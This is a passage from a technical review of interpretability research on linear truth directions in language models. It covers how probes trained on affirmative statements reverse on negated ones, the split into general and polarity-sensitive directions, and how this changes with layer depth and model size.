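To check whether their truth probes were detecting probable text rather than truth, Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset called likely. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The passages were ordinary web-like text and made no factual claims. Probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are anticorrelated.

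Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models linearly represent truth-relevant information beyond the plausibility of text. This conclusion is sound for *t_G*. The correlation between probability and truth changes sign between affirmative and negated statements, so a probability signal can't separate true from false in the same direction for both. But the control doesn't rule out that *t_P* represents probability, because a probe along *t_P* should, like probability, do well on affirmative statements and worse than chance on negated ones.

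The size of the correlations gives a rough reason to doubt that *t_P* represents only probability. If log probabilities follow bell curves of equal width for true and false statements, a correlation of −0.63 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.13. Probes trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closer to a complete reversal than probability alone would give. However, the correlation comes from a different model and uses the probability of the whole sentence, which also depends on how rare the city's name is. The probability of the country name alone might track *τp* more closely.

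A transformer computes the probability of "France" at the token before "France", and finishes computing it only at the last layer. Layer 7 at the full stop can use only the outputs of layer 6 and earlier, so an early *t_P* can't be the model's final text probability. It could be a preliminary estimate, but one that favours "France" after "Paris is not in" is very close to an association between "Paris" and "France".

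One result may support the probability reading. Marks and Tegmark added the mean-difference direction from the likely dataset to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false Spanish translations, then had the model label each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". This closed 70% of the gap between the model's answers on false and true statements, compared with 85% for the direction from cities and neg_cities. They suggested that the 0.95 correlation on the translation dataset might be responsible, but left the question open. All the test statements were affirmative, and for those *t_G* and *t_P* both point from false to true, so a direction made up mostly of *t_P* could have had this effect. On negated translations, such a direction should push the answers toward "FALSE" instead.

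### An exclusive-or of truth and "not"

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". The XOR of whether a sentence is true and whether it contains "not" matches *τp* exactly. It is "yes" for "Paris is in France", which is true and has no "not", and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and has a "not". It is "no" for both sentences about Japan.

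The XOR relation is also reversible, since each of truth, association and "not" is the XOR of the other two. Finding all three in a layer therefore doesn't show which the model computed from which.

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, tested whether linear probes can read the XOR of two features from a model's activations. Marks set out to disprove Rohin Shah's suggestion that models often represent such XORs. If two features lie along perpendicular axes, their four combinations form a square, and the XOR puts opposite corners in the same class. No straight line can separate those classes, so a linear probe can read the XOR only if the activations also vary along another direction.

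Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of the city statements and their negations, and trained probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. The probes classified the XOR of truth and "not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. They did the same for every other XOR he tried, including that of "Alice" and "not", which has no evident use in the model. When he subtracted the mean activation of the affirmative statements from those statements, and likewise for the negated ones, probes could no longer detect "not" but could still classify the XOR of "not" and truth. Bürger and colleagues apply the same centring before they fit *t_P*.

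A readable *t_P* could therefore be a by-product with no role in the computation. Marks thought it most plausible that a probe for an arbitrary XOR adds up weak signals from many features the model computes for other reasons. One reply to Marks's post proposed interference, in which the model computes a feature slightly differently when another feature is present. The truth signal would then differ slightly in sentences with "not". Interference could explain a *t_P* that is small compared with *t_G*, but is unlikely to explain one that is larger. Another reply argued that an XOR with "not" may be useful because it would capture the word's effect. That is also compatible with association, since the useful XOR could be the one that turns association into truth.

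By-product XORs also tend to be weak. In Marks's plots, "not" appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onward. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found something similar in a small artificial network. A probe could read the XOR of two inputs, but by the paper's formulas, its weight vector had to be about 2.4 times as long as for one input alone. Standard training penalizes large weights, so a probe that could use either signal will mostly use the basic feature.

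In early layers, the predictions of a probe trained on affirmative sentences flip when "not" is added. If truth were the basic feature and *t_P* its weak by-product, the probe should rely on truth and keep working, so *t_P* must be the stronger signal in those layers.

The order of the layers is also a problem for this reading. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so a model can't compute an XOR of truth before it computes truth. *t_P* dominates the early layers, where *t_G* is weak but already measurable. A model could in principle compute a faint truth signal there and then a much stronger XOR from it. But it would be odd to amplify the XOR before truth itself, and association explains the order without that step. The XOR reading is more plausible for whatever remains of *t_P* in later layers, once truth is available.

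### Number comparisons

In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the larger_than and smaller_than datasets, so a reversal doesn't require "not". Word association can't explain this, because "fifty-one" and "sixty-seven" are equally associated in either order. An XOR of truth with the word "not" can't explain it either, because neither dataset contains that word.

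A signal for "the first number is larger" would explain the direction's behavior on number comparisons, because it matches truth in larger_than and falsehood in smaller_than. In general terms, the model represents a relation between two things but has not yet combined it with the word that determines whether the relation makes the statement true or false. For cities, the relation is association and the word is "not", while for numbers, the relation is order and the word is "larger" or "smaller".

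Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing each probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs can achieve on their own. A classifier that compares the two numbers and ignores the word between them would have an AUROC of 1 on larger_than and 0 on smaller_than. Since this classifier already produces a complete reversal, a reversed probe gives no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the order of the numbers.

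In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, by contrast, true and false versions of the same comparisons separated only along *t_G* when Bürger and colleagues projected them onto the two directions fitted on their six topics. Their classifier TTPD, which does not use *t_P*, correctly classified 98% of larger_than and 99% of smaller_than without training on either. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, and its results varied much more between training runs.

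Bürger and colleagues take this to mean that the model does not always categorize a statement as affirmative or negated, and here uses neither category. The association reading doesn't need a third category. If *t_P* represents an association between two terms, number comparisons contain no such association for it to represent.

The XOR reading does not easily explain this result. In sentences without "not", the XOR is the same as truth, so true comparisons should score higher along *t_P*. The reading could still hold if the model combines truth with an internal polarity category that these sentences lack, but that would need separate evidence. For text probability, the prediction depends on whether the model assigns higher probability to true comparisons. Dozens of numbers could complete each sentence, so the difference may be small.

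The projection shows that number comparisons don't use the *t_P* of cities, translations and the other topics. But LLaMA3-8B-Instruct could still have a separate direction for numerical order, which a plot of *t_G* against *t_P* wouldn't show. If it does, *t_P* would be specific to recalled facts, and other relations would have their own reversing directions.

### Measurements that would decide

The evidence best supports interpreting the early *t_P* as association, but text probability overlaps with association too much to rule out. *t_P* could also contain some of both, since it is an average over everything that varies with *τp*.

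Researchers could measure the cosine between *t_P* and a text-probability direction at each layer. They would have to fit the second direction on general text, such as the *likely* dataset, because probability and association are correlated in city statements. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, but activations vary along far fewer directions, so a direction fitted to shuffled labels would be a better baseline. A cosine near that baseline would be strong evidence against the view that *t_P* represents text probability. A high cosine would be harder to interpret, because associated words are usually probable too.

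Testing whether *t_P* tracks probability or association requires sentences in which the two differ. A prompt could begin with a list of false statements, such as "Rome is in Peru" and "Cairo is in Norway", so that the model assigns a higher probability to "Japan" as the ending of "Paris is in". Paris would still be associated with France. The score of "Paris is in Japan" should then rise if *t_P* tracks probability and stay low if it tracks association.

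The most direct test of the XOR reading is to intervene on the activations, which Bürger and colleagues name as future work. If the model computes *t_P* from truth, removing the *t_G* component in an early layer should weaken *t_P* in later layers. If it computes truth from association and the presence of "not", removing *t_P* early should prevent *t_G* from forming.

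## How the two directions change from layer to layer

In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth axes of affirmative and negated city statements start out pointing in opposite directions and end up pointing in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark show this in *The Geometry of Truth* with PCA plots at three of the model's 40 layers. Each plot shows the centred activations for both datasets, cities and neg_cities, on the same two axes.

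| Layer | Axes of cities and neg_cities | What this implies about the lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | opposite | *t_P* much longer than *t_G* |
| 11 | roughly perpendicular | *t_P* and *t_G* about equal |
| 15 | aligned | *t_G* much longer than *t_P* |

The last column follows from *t_A · t_N* = |*t_G*|² − |*t_P*|².

Growth in *t_G* alone can produce the rotation of the axes that Marks and Tegmark describe, without *t_G* or *t_P* changing direction. Suppose *t_P* has length 4 in every layer, while *t_G*, at right angles to it, grows in length from 1 to 4 to 12. The cosine between *t_A* and *t_N* then rises from −0.88 to 0 to 0.8. This is close to Marks and Tegmark's own interpretation, in which the model first computes something like close association and later computes a more abstract feature and makes it more prominent.

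The plots don't include measured angles, and they show only the two directions along which the data vary most. A small *t_P* could therefore remain at layer 15 without being visible.

The interactive charts that accompany *The Geometry of Truth* cover an older model, the original LLaMA-13B. Its axes also start out opposite and are perpendicular by layer 12. Pairs of city statements joined by "and" separate into true and false four layers later than single statements do. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model builds concepts in stages, so composite ones take longer. Negation may be delayed for the same reason.

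### A probe at every layer

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trains a separate logistic regression probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instead of taking three snapshots. Each probe is trained on 1,116 affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes get almost all negated statements backwards, labeling true ones false and false ones true. In the middle layers, they begin to transfer well to negated statements.

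To explain the reversal, the paper measures each direction's share of the truth-related variance, meaning the fraction that lies along that direction. Truth-related variance is the variance left in Bürger and colleagues' data after centring and averaging. If *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular, their shares are proportional to their squared lengths, which gives the last two columns below.

| Layer | Share along *t_P* | Share along *t_G* | Length of *t_P* divided by length of *t_G* | Implied cosine of *t_A* and *t_N* |
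|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | 1.9 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | smaller | larger | below 1 | positive |

The two measurements agree. The probes reverse while *t_P* is longer than *t_G*, the two shares become equal at layer 12, and the probes transfer once *t_G* is longer.

An AUROC can also change much faster than the lengths of *t_G* and *t_P* do. Say *t_P* has length 4 and each group of scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. As *t_G* grows from 3.5 to 4.5, the AUROC of an affirmative-trained mean-difference probe on negated statements rises from about 0.02 to about 0.98. So when a probe suddenly starts to work at some layer, the model hasn't necessarily started computing something new there.

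At layer 7 the two shares add up to 0.48, compared with 0.66 at layer 12. More than half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 therefore lies outside the plane of *t_G* and *t_P*, which suggests that different topics have less in common there. The implied cosine of −0.58 describes an average over topics, so the city statements could be more strongly reversed.

The share of 0.10 for *t_G* at layer 7 is also weak evidence that a general truth direction exists at that layer. Even if the twelve true-minus-false differences in Bürger and colleagues' data were equally long and at right angles to one another, their average would account for one twelfth of the variance, or about 0.08. The actual baseline depends on how the differences are related. An AUROC along *t_G* on a held-out topic at layer 7 would be better evidence. The numbers are compatible with the paper's conclusion that the model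 has not yet computed truth in its early layers.

The direction that probes find for simple factual statements also becomes more stable with depth. It differs from one early layer to another, changes sharply in the middle of the network, and is similar across later layers. A probe trained at layer 7 would therefore be a poor choice for layer 25, even on affirmative sentences.

### Where the network applies "not"

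Probing shows that the balance between the two directions changes across layers, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network cause the change. Research on how models process negation gives some idea, but most of it is about how a model completes a sentence or answers a question, not how it represents a finished statement.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful comparison because one of its two main models is Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of the model in the probing experiment. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues gave it prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", along with affirmative versions. By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it. This information about polarity is separate from *t_P*.

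They then interfered with attention, the part of each layer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a few neighbouring layers at a time, they let the prompt's final token attend only to itself and the first token in the text, which carries no content. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the restricted layers were around layer 14, so the result of combining "not" with "amphibian" evidently reaches the final token at about that depth.

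Together with the probing results, this suggests a plausible order of events. Information about "not" reaches the negated word by layer 4, *t_P* dominates at layer 7, *t_G* catches up at layer 12, attention around layer 14 carries the negated meaning onward, and *t_G* has overtaken *t_P* by layer 16. The model has information about "not" for several layers before it makes full use of it, as the association reading of *t_P* predicts. But the match is only suggestive, because one experiment used the base model and the other the instruction-trained one, and they examined different positions in the text (the end of an unfinished sentence and a full stop).

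Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar delay in Gemma 3-12B-IT, an instruction-trained model from Google with 48 layers. They used pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and swapped selected pieces of the attention output between the model's runs on the two questions. Information from "not" went first to words such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and the effect reached the final token in layers 22 to 25. The direct route from "not" to the final token had little effect.

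The change that "not" produced at the final token was much the same for every question. At layer 22, its average cosine with the mean change over all questions was 0.85. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted this mean change at about layer 25, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. A change that doesn't depend on the answer behaves like the polarity direction and can't separate true statements from false ones on its own. The model still has to combine it with information about Spain, which it does in later layers. There, some attention heads (units that each do part of a layer's copying) copy less information from "Spain", and some neurons raise the probability of alternatives such as "Paris".

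The two studies disagree about the main mechanism. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model mostly builds a representation of "not Y", such as "solid" for "not gas", and only weakly suppresses Y. Yoon and colleagues argue that the model suppresses the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative of the same type, without using the original answer to work out what to exclude.

Zhou and colleagues' evidence comes from translating the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 into vocabulary. A language model acting as judge found words related to "not Y" among the ten most promoted in at least one layer for more than 80% of prompts, and suppressed words related to Y for more than 30%. A prompt counted if just one of as many as 90 words was suitable, so the 80% is a lenient count, although the same rule applied to suppression. The disagreement may also come from the prompts, because "not a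 gas" has an obvious opposite, unlike "not the capital of Spain".

Neither account applies directly to truth. To represent "Paris is not in Japan" as true, a model has to combine the mismatch between Paris and Japan with "not", but it doesn't need to find another country for Paris. No experiment has yet traced this combining step from *t_P* to *t_G*.

The evidence is stronger that "not" exists as a separate signal that the model could use in this step. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations between negated and affirmative versions of the same sentences. They added or subtracted the resulting direction while six models translated other sentences. They tried layers from 10% to 55% of each model's depth and used the best one. For English sentences, adding the direction introduced a negation in 87% to 99% of translations,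 and subtracting it removed one in 77% to 95%. Random directions typically had no effect.

A researcher could connect the two lines of work by adding the polarity direction to "Paris is in France" before layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checking whether the sentence's score along *t_G* changes from true to false in later layers. If the score did change, the model would be computing this score partly from polarity.

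### Relative depth in other models

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeats its probing on three more instruction-trained models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. In all four models, probes generalize strongly among plain, negated and conjoined city statements, so the late stage in which truth transfers across "not" also occurs outside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the paper computes the shares of *t_G* and *t_P* only for that model, so it doesn't establish whether the two shares cross at a similar relative depth in the other three, or how much of *t_P* is left afterwards.

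Other studies allow a rough comparison. The first three rows below cover the balance between the truth directions, and the others cover how models process "not".

| Model | Layers in total | Finding | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | truth axes roughly perpendicular | 11–12 | 28–30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | *t_G* and *t_P* have equal shares | 12 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | *t_P* still longer than *t_G* | 14 | 50% |
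| GPT-2 Small | 12 | sensitivity to "not" concentrated here | 4–6 | 33–50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | attention carries the negated meaning to the final token | about 14 | 44% |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 48 | effect of "not" reaches the final token | 22–25 | 46–52% |

All of these fall between about a quarter and a half of the way through the network, but the crossover doesn't come at a fixed fraction of depth. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between *t_A* and *t_N* is negative at layer 14, so the crossover comes after the halfway point, if at all. Layer 14 is close to layer 16, where the truth signal on Vicidomini's affirmative-style test pairs peaks, so it was not an unusually early choice. Comparing a small and a large model at one layer each can therefore confuse a difference in depth with a difference in size.

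The GPT-2 result comes from a few attention heads, including one that *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* labels L5H11. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), by contrast, the heads with the strongest effects in GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B are in the late layers as well as the middle ones. The tasks required the models to identify the negation word or the words it applies to, so some of the late heads may help produce the answer rather than interpret "not".

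### Is the second dimension only a transition?

Bürger and colleagues found two truth directions of similar strength at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* objects that this layer happens to fall in the middle of a change across the model's layers, so the presence of two directions there seems to reflect a stage of processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

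Bürger and colleagues chose the layer with the widest gap between true and false statements relative to their scatter, which strengthens this objection. If *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular, the squared distance between true and false statements in either polarity is proportional to |*t_G*|² + |*t_P*|². Their rule therefore favours layers where both directions are strong, and so where truth looks two-dimensional, over layers where only one is strong.

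So layer 12 isn't representative of the whole network. In early layers, one reversing direction describes most of what the topics have in common, and in late layers a single general direction may be enough for classification. But "universal" can also refer to topics or models, and these differences between layers don't count against a *t_G* that works across topics. If anything, they suggest that researchers should look for that direction later than layer 12.

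The first LLaMA-13B, LLaMA-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all begin with *t_P* dominant and move toward *t_G*. If every model did this, the order of the stages would be a general fact about how language models process negated statements, but the evidence doesn't yet show that. All three models belong to one family, and the charts for the first LLaMA-13B show the axes only up to the point where they are perpendicular. The Gemma-2 models are known to reach the late stage, while Qwen2.5-1.5B is still in the early one at the layer where Vicidomini measured it.

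The objection is weakest if it means that *t_P* disappears. The paper describes *t_P* as decaying after layer 12, but it measures the share of the variance, which can fall because something else grows. If *t_P* keeps a length of 4 while *t_G* grows from 2 to 8, and nothing else varies, the share of *t_P* falls from 80% to 20%. There is also reason to expect some of *t_P* to remain, because layers add to the vector rather than replace it. Whatever an early layer wrote at the full stop stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

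Good transfer also doesn't show that *t_P* has disappeared, because a probe can transfer almost perfectly while *t_P* is still easy to detect. For example, if *t_G* has length 4 and *t_P* has length 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the cosine between *t_A* and *t_N* is 0.88, and a mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements is almost perfect on negated ones. Yet a probe along *t_P* still has an AUROC of about 0.92 on affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones.

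Zhou and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models keep using associations after they have processed "not". When they stopped the final token from attending to the rest of the prompt from layer 17 onward, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. They attribute the errors to attention heads that promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". The result shows that the association can still affect the output several layers after *t_G* has caught up, but not that *t_P* survives at the final token itself, because these heads retrieve the association from earlier tokens.

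Researchers could easily measure *t_P* directly. For each layer, they could report its length relative to the scatter of individual statements and the AUROC along it on held-out topics, separately for affirmative and negated statements. If the AUROC in late layers were near 0.5 for both, the second dimension would have faded out. If it stayed high for affirmative statements and low for negated ones, *t_P* would still be present but smaller than *t_G*.

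## What changes as models grow

A larger model might have a general truth direction, *t_G*, that a smaller model lacks. Or both might have one, but it might be longer than *t_P* only in the larger model. Training on both polarities can distinguish these cases because it recovers a *t_G* that exists but is too short for transfer.

Most published comparisons of model sizes test only whether truth directions transfer, usually at one layer per model, so an effect of layer depth can be mistaken for an effect of model size.

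### Number comparisons in three sizes of LLaMA-2

For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on the larger_than and smaller_than sentences together, in three sizes of LLaMA-2.

| Model | What the plots show |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | sentences cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain "eighty" |
| LLaMA-2-13B | true and false separate in opposite directions in the two datasets |
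| LLaMA-2-70B | true and false separate in the same direction in both |

Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent more general abstractions as they grow, from surface features in small models to something like truth in large ones.

The plots show sentences with "larger" and "smaller", none of which contains "not", and LLaMA-2-13B represents this pair of opposites differently from negation. At layer 15, true and false city statements already separate along a common axis with and without "not", while true and false number comparisons still separate in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". The model size at which number comparisons line up is therefore weak evidence of the size at which negated statements do.

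The 7B plot also shows no reversal, since it has no visible truth axis to reverse. The model may still have a signal for these sentences. In a comment on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise*, a *Geometry of Truth* co-author reports that separate plots of the two datasets looked similar in 7B and 13B, and that the truth axis was missing only from the joint 7B plot.

The way PCA works suggests a possible reason. Suppose true and false separate along one axis in larger_than and along a perpendicular axis in smaller_than. In the joint plot, each axis separates only half of the sentences, so the variance along it drops by about half. A feature that both datasets share, such as the word "eighty", keeps its variance and can dominate the top components. If the two truth axes were parallel, pointing the same way or opposite ways, the truth signal would keep its variance too. The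 two datasets may therefore separate along unrelated directions in 7B, which would mean that the axes don't simply turn from opposite to aligned as the model grows. This is a guess from plots, and confirming it would require measuring the angles between the axes.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on all the others. On average, the probes generalized better in the 13B and 70B models than in the 7B model. In the two larger models, every type of probe trained on larger_than and smaller_than scored above 95% on the Spanish translations, which have a very different subject and sentence structure. Mass-mean probes did worse than logistic regression and CCS in the 7B model but about as well in the larger models. Only two of the test sets consist of sentences negated with "not", so the averages don't show that transfer across negation in particular improves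 with size.

Contrary to the trend, mass-mean probes trained on cities and neg_cities together performed poorly in the 70B model, and Marks and Tegmark do not explain why. This is hard to reconcile with the two-direction account. When a training set contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, *t_P* cancels out of the difference between the true and false means, leaving *t_G* for cities. If *t_G* grows with model size, this probe should have been among the best.

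Part of the loss may occur because the probe no longer uses *t_P*. Affirmative statements separate along *t_G* + *t_P*, so a probe along *t_G* alone misses part of the signal, and most of the test sets are largely affirmative. The same comment describes a mild case in 13B, where adding neg_cities to the training data made probes slightly worse on affirmative Spanish translations. But training on larger_than and smaller_than together should also cancel a reversing signal, and those mass-mean probes did well in 70B.

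The mean-difference direction itself does not seem wrong. When Marks and Tegmark added it to the 70B model's activations on false Spanish translations, it closed 81% of the gap between the model's answers on false and true translations, more than any other direction they tried in that model. Perhaps unrelated features vary strongly along it in some test sets and obscure the truth signal, and a plain mean-difference probe does not correct for this.

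### Transfer across "not" from 7 to 70 billion parameters

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts, separately for each of the six topics Bürger and colleagues had used. They tried logistic regression, mass-mean probes, a multilayer perceptron and a linear support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. For each model, they followed Bürger and colleagues in choosing the layer where the gap between true and false statements was widest relative to their scatter.

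They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5.

| Model | Layers in total | Layer probed | Relative depth | Successful topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 12 | 38% | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 13 | 33% | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 | 38% | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 33 | 41% | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 80 | 33 | 41% | 6 of 6 |

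The instruction-trained versions of the three smaller models had the same counts as their base versions. Within each Llama generation, the larger model did better.

The 0.5 threshold is very low, since an AUROC of 0.51 passes just as 0.99 does. If a model's AUROCs were scattered at random around 0.5, it would pass on four or more of the six topics about a third of the time, on all six about 1.6% of the time, and on none about 1.6% of the time. The failure of Llama-2-7B and the success of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct are therefore informative, but passing on four topics is only weak evidence that probes transfer.

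The choice of layers is also a reason to expect AUROCs near 0.5 in the two models with that count. Bao and colleagues probed layers 12 and 13, about where *t_G* catches up with *t_P* in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B and in LLaMA-2-13B, so they may have measured both models in the middle of the crossover.

*How well do truth probes generalise* offers some evidence that probes from later layers transfer better than those from early layers. The post compares about 1,500 probes in the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B, covering eight probing methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Probes at layer 9 or earlier did poorly on datasets other than their own. From layer 13 onward, 36% of probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on the test dataset. The best probe was at layer 21. Layer 13 is therefore at the shallow end of the useful range, and a later layer might also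 have given better transfer between statements with and without "not". The datasets mostly differ in subject and format, so the results support only the general point about depth.

The rule for choosing a layer hardly worked for Llama-2-7B. Bao and colleagues found a clear peak only for Spanish translations and little separation on the other topics. They suggest that this model represents truth differently across topics. If so, its failures on negated statements may partly reflect a weak truth signal at the chosen layer rather than a strong one with the wrong sign. An AUROC of 0.02 indicates a strong signal with the wrong sign, whereas 0.45 is close to chance.

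### Is the model or the probe to blame?

Bao and colleagues argue that the failure on negated sentences comes from the language model rather than from the probing methods, which Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed. All four kinds of probe transferred on all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so simple probes are good enough when the model represents truth consistently. The choice of probe made almost no difference from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upward. They conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models.

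A control experiment tested whether probes would find a truth direction even in an untrained model. When the weights of Llama-3.1-8B were replaced with random numbers, probes for animal statements had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements. With the trained weights, all four probes reached 1.0, so they were evidently detecting something the model had learned.

The argument counts against the idea that linear probes are too simple, but it doesn't show that the weaker models lack a general truth direction, because every probe in the experiment was trained only on affirmative statements. Bao and colleagues could support their stronger claim by training probes on both affirmative and negated statements in Llama-2-7B and testing them on new negated statements, but they didn't run that experiment.

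They left out TTPD, the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on *t_G*, because they expected it to offer little advantage in capable models, where the affirmative and general directions become more alike. That reason fits this narrower reading. In the equation, the two directions become more alike when *t_G* grows relative to *t_P*, so a small model could have both directions and still fail the test.

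### A recoverable direction at 1.5 billion parameters

In an independent preprint published in July 2026, Vicidomini measured truth directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters as Llama-2-7B. Each fact in the experiment had four versions, true and false, affirmative and negated. The direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts but reversed on negated ones, where its AUROC was 0.079. The general truth direction, *t_G*, still reached 0.954 on the negated facts.

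If *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular, the cosine of −0.415 between *t_A* and *t_N* fixes the ratio of their lengths:

|*t_G*|² / |*t_P*|² = (1 − 0.415) / (1 + 0.415) ≈ 0.41

The square root is about 0.64, so *t_G* was about 0.64 times as long as *t_P*.

The AUROCs suggest that assuming perpendicularity isn't quite right. If true and false statements were equally far apart and equally scattered whether affirmative or negated, a cosine of −0.415 would give an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated facts, assuming normally distributed groups. The measured AUROC was lower. True and false negated statements may lie further apart than affirmative ones, or scatter less. But even if *t_N* were 1.6 times as long as *t_A*, the ratio of *t_G* to *t_P* would be 0.68, so the conclusion barely changes.

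Another analysis in the preprint also suggests that *t_P* is longer than *t_G*. Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, took the difference between the true and false statement in each, and looked for the dominant direction among these differences without using polarity labels. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with *t_P* and 0.157 with *t_G*. Under the equation, every difference is either 2(*t_G* + *t_P*) or 2(*t_G* − *t_P*). If there are equally many of each and *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular, the dominant direction is the longer of the two.

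This result comes from only one small model, and the cross-validation held out individual facts. Bürger and colleagues ran a harder test in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, holding out whole topics. These two experiments and the one on Qwen3-32B in *Social Priors* differ too much for their scores to show a trend, but together they show that *t_G* can be recovered in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Whether *t_G* is strong enough for transfer may depend on model size.

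### A late crossover or none at all

The balance in Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 also occurs in a larger model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the implied cosine passes through −0.415 between layers 7 and 12, before *t_G* overtakes *t_P*. *t_G* might also overtake *t_P* in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a few layers after the one that Vicidomini measured.

Model size could therefore matter in two ways. In a small model, *t_G* might overtake *t_P* only in deeper layers, so a probe would work on both affirmative and negated statements only there. Or *t_G* might never overtake *t_P*. A comparison at one layer can't distinguish these possibilities. Someone who wants a working probe could use a deeper layer in the first case but would need negated training data in the second.

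Differences in relative depth don't explain the trend in Bao and colleagues' table, because all the layers lie between 33% and 41% of the way through the network. But the Llama models cross over in roughly this range, so even a small shift in depth could change the result. Qwen2.5-1.5B still showed a flip at 50%, later than any known crossover in the Llama models. If this difference were due to size, it would suggest that small models need a larger fraction of their layers to reach the crossover. It could equally be due to other differences between Qwen and Llama.

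*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* provides the best evidence that small models can reach the later stage. In its experiments, probes transferred between affirmative and negated statements about cities even in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B.

Gemma-2-2b is not a typical small model, though, because Google trained it partly to reproduce a larger model's predictions (distillation). Some of its representations may therefore come from the larger model. Cities are also an easy topic. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows that the gap between true and false statements is largest at different layers for different tasks, so using one layer for all topics could work for some and miss the crossover for others.

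### Training data and model generation

Bao and colleagues' series mixes two generations of Llama, so the differences in their table between 7 and 70 billion parameters can't be attributed to size alone. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, and the newer models also differ in vocabulary and in how Meta filtered the training text. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on as many topics as Llama-2-13B despite having fewer parameters.

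Mistral-7B is the clearest sign that size isn't the only factor. When Bao and colleagues ran the same test on it, probes transferred on four topics, with scientific facts a borderline case. In Llama-2-7B, they transferred on none, although the two models are about the same size and were probed at nearly the same layer (13 in one, 12 in the other). Bao and colleagues link transfer to general capability, and they place Mistral-7B between Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B on that measure. Capability fits the pattern better than parameter count does, but it depends on size, data and training method together, so it doesn't identify the cause.

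Comparisons within a generation are more useful because the training data are similar. The count rises from zero to four between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and from four to five between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, or to six with instruction training. Both increases are in the expected direction. The first is large, but the second consists of only one or two more topics rising above chance.

Two other differences are less worrying. Bao and colleagues rounded the 70B models' weights to eight bits each to fit the models on their hardware. Rounding is more likely to weaken a truth signal than to create one, so it can't easily explain why the 70B models did best. Mixing base and instruction-trained models is probably a minor problem for Llama-3.1-8B, because its truth directions are very similar before and after instruction training, according to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025).

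### Factual knowledge

Larger models have also learned more facts. If a model hasn't learned which country a city is in, its activations can't separate true from false statements about that city, with or without "not". An increase in AUROC with size might therefore reflect better recall and have nothing to do with negation.

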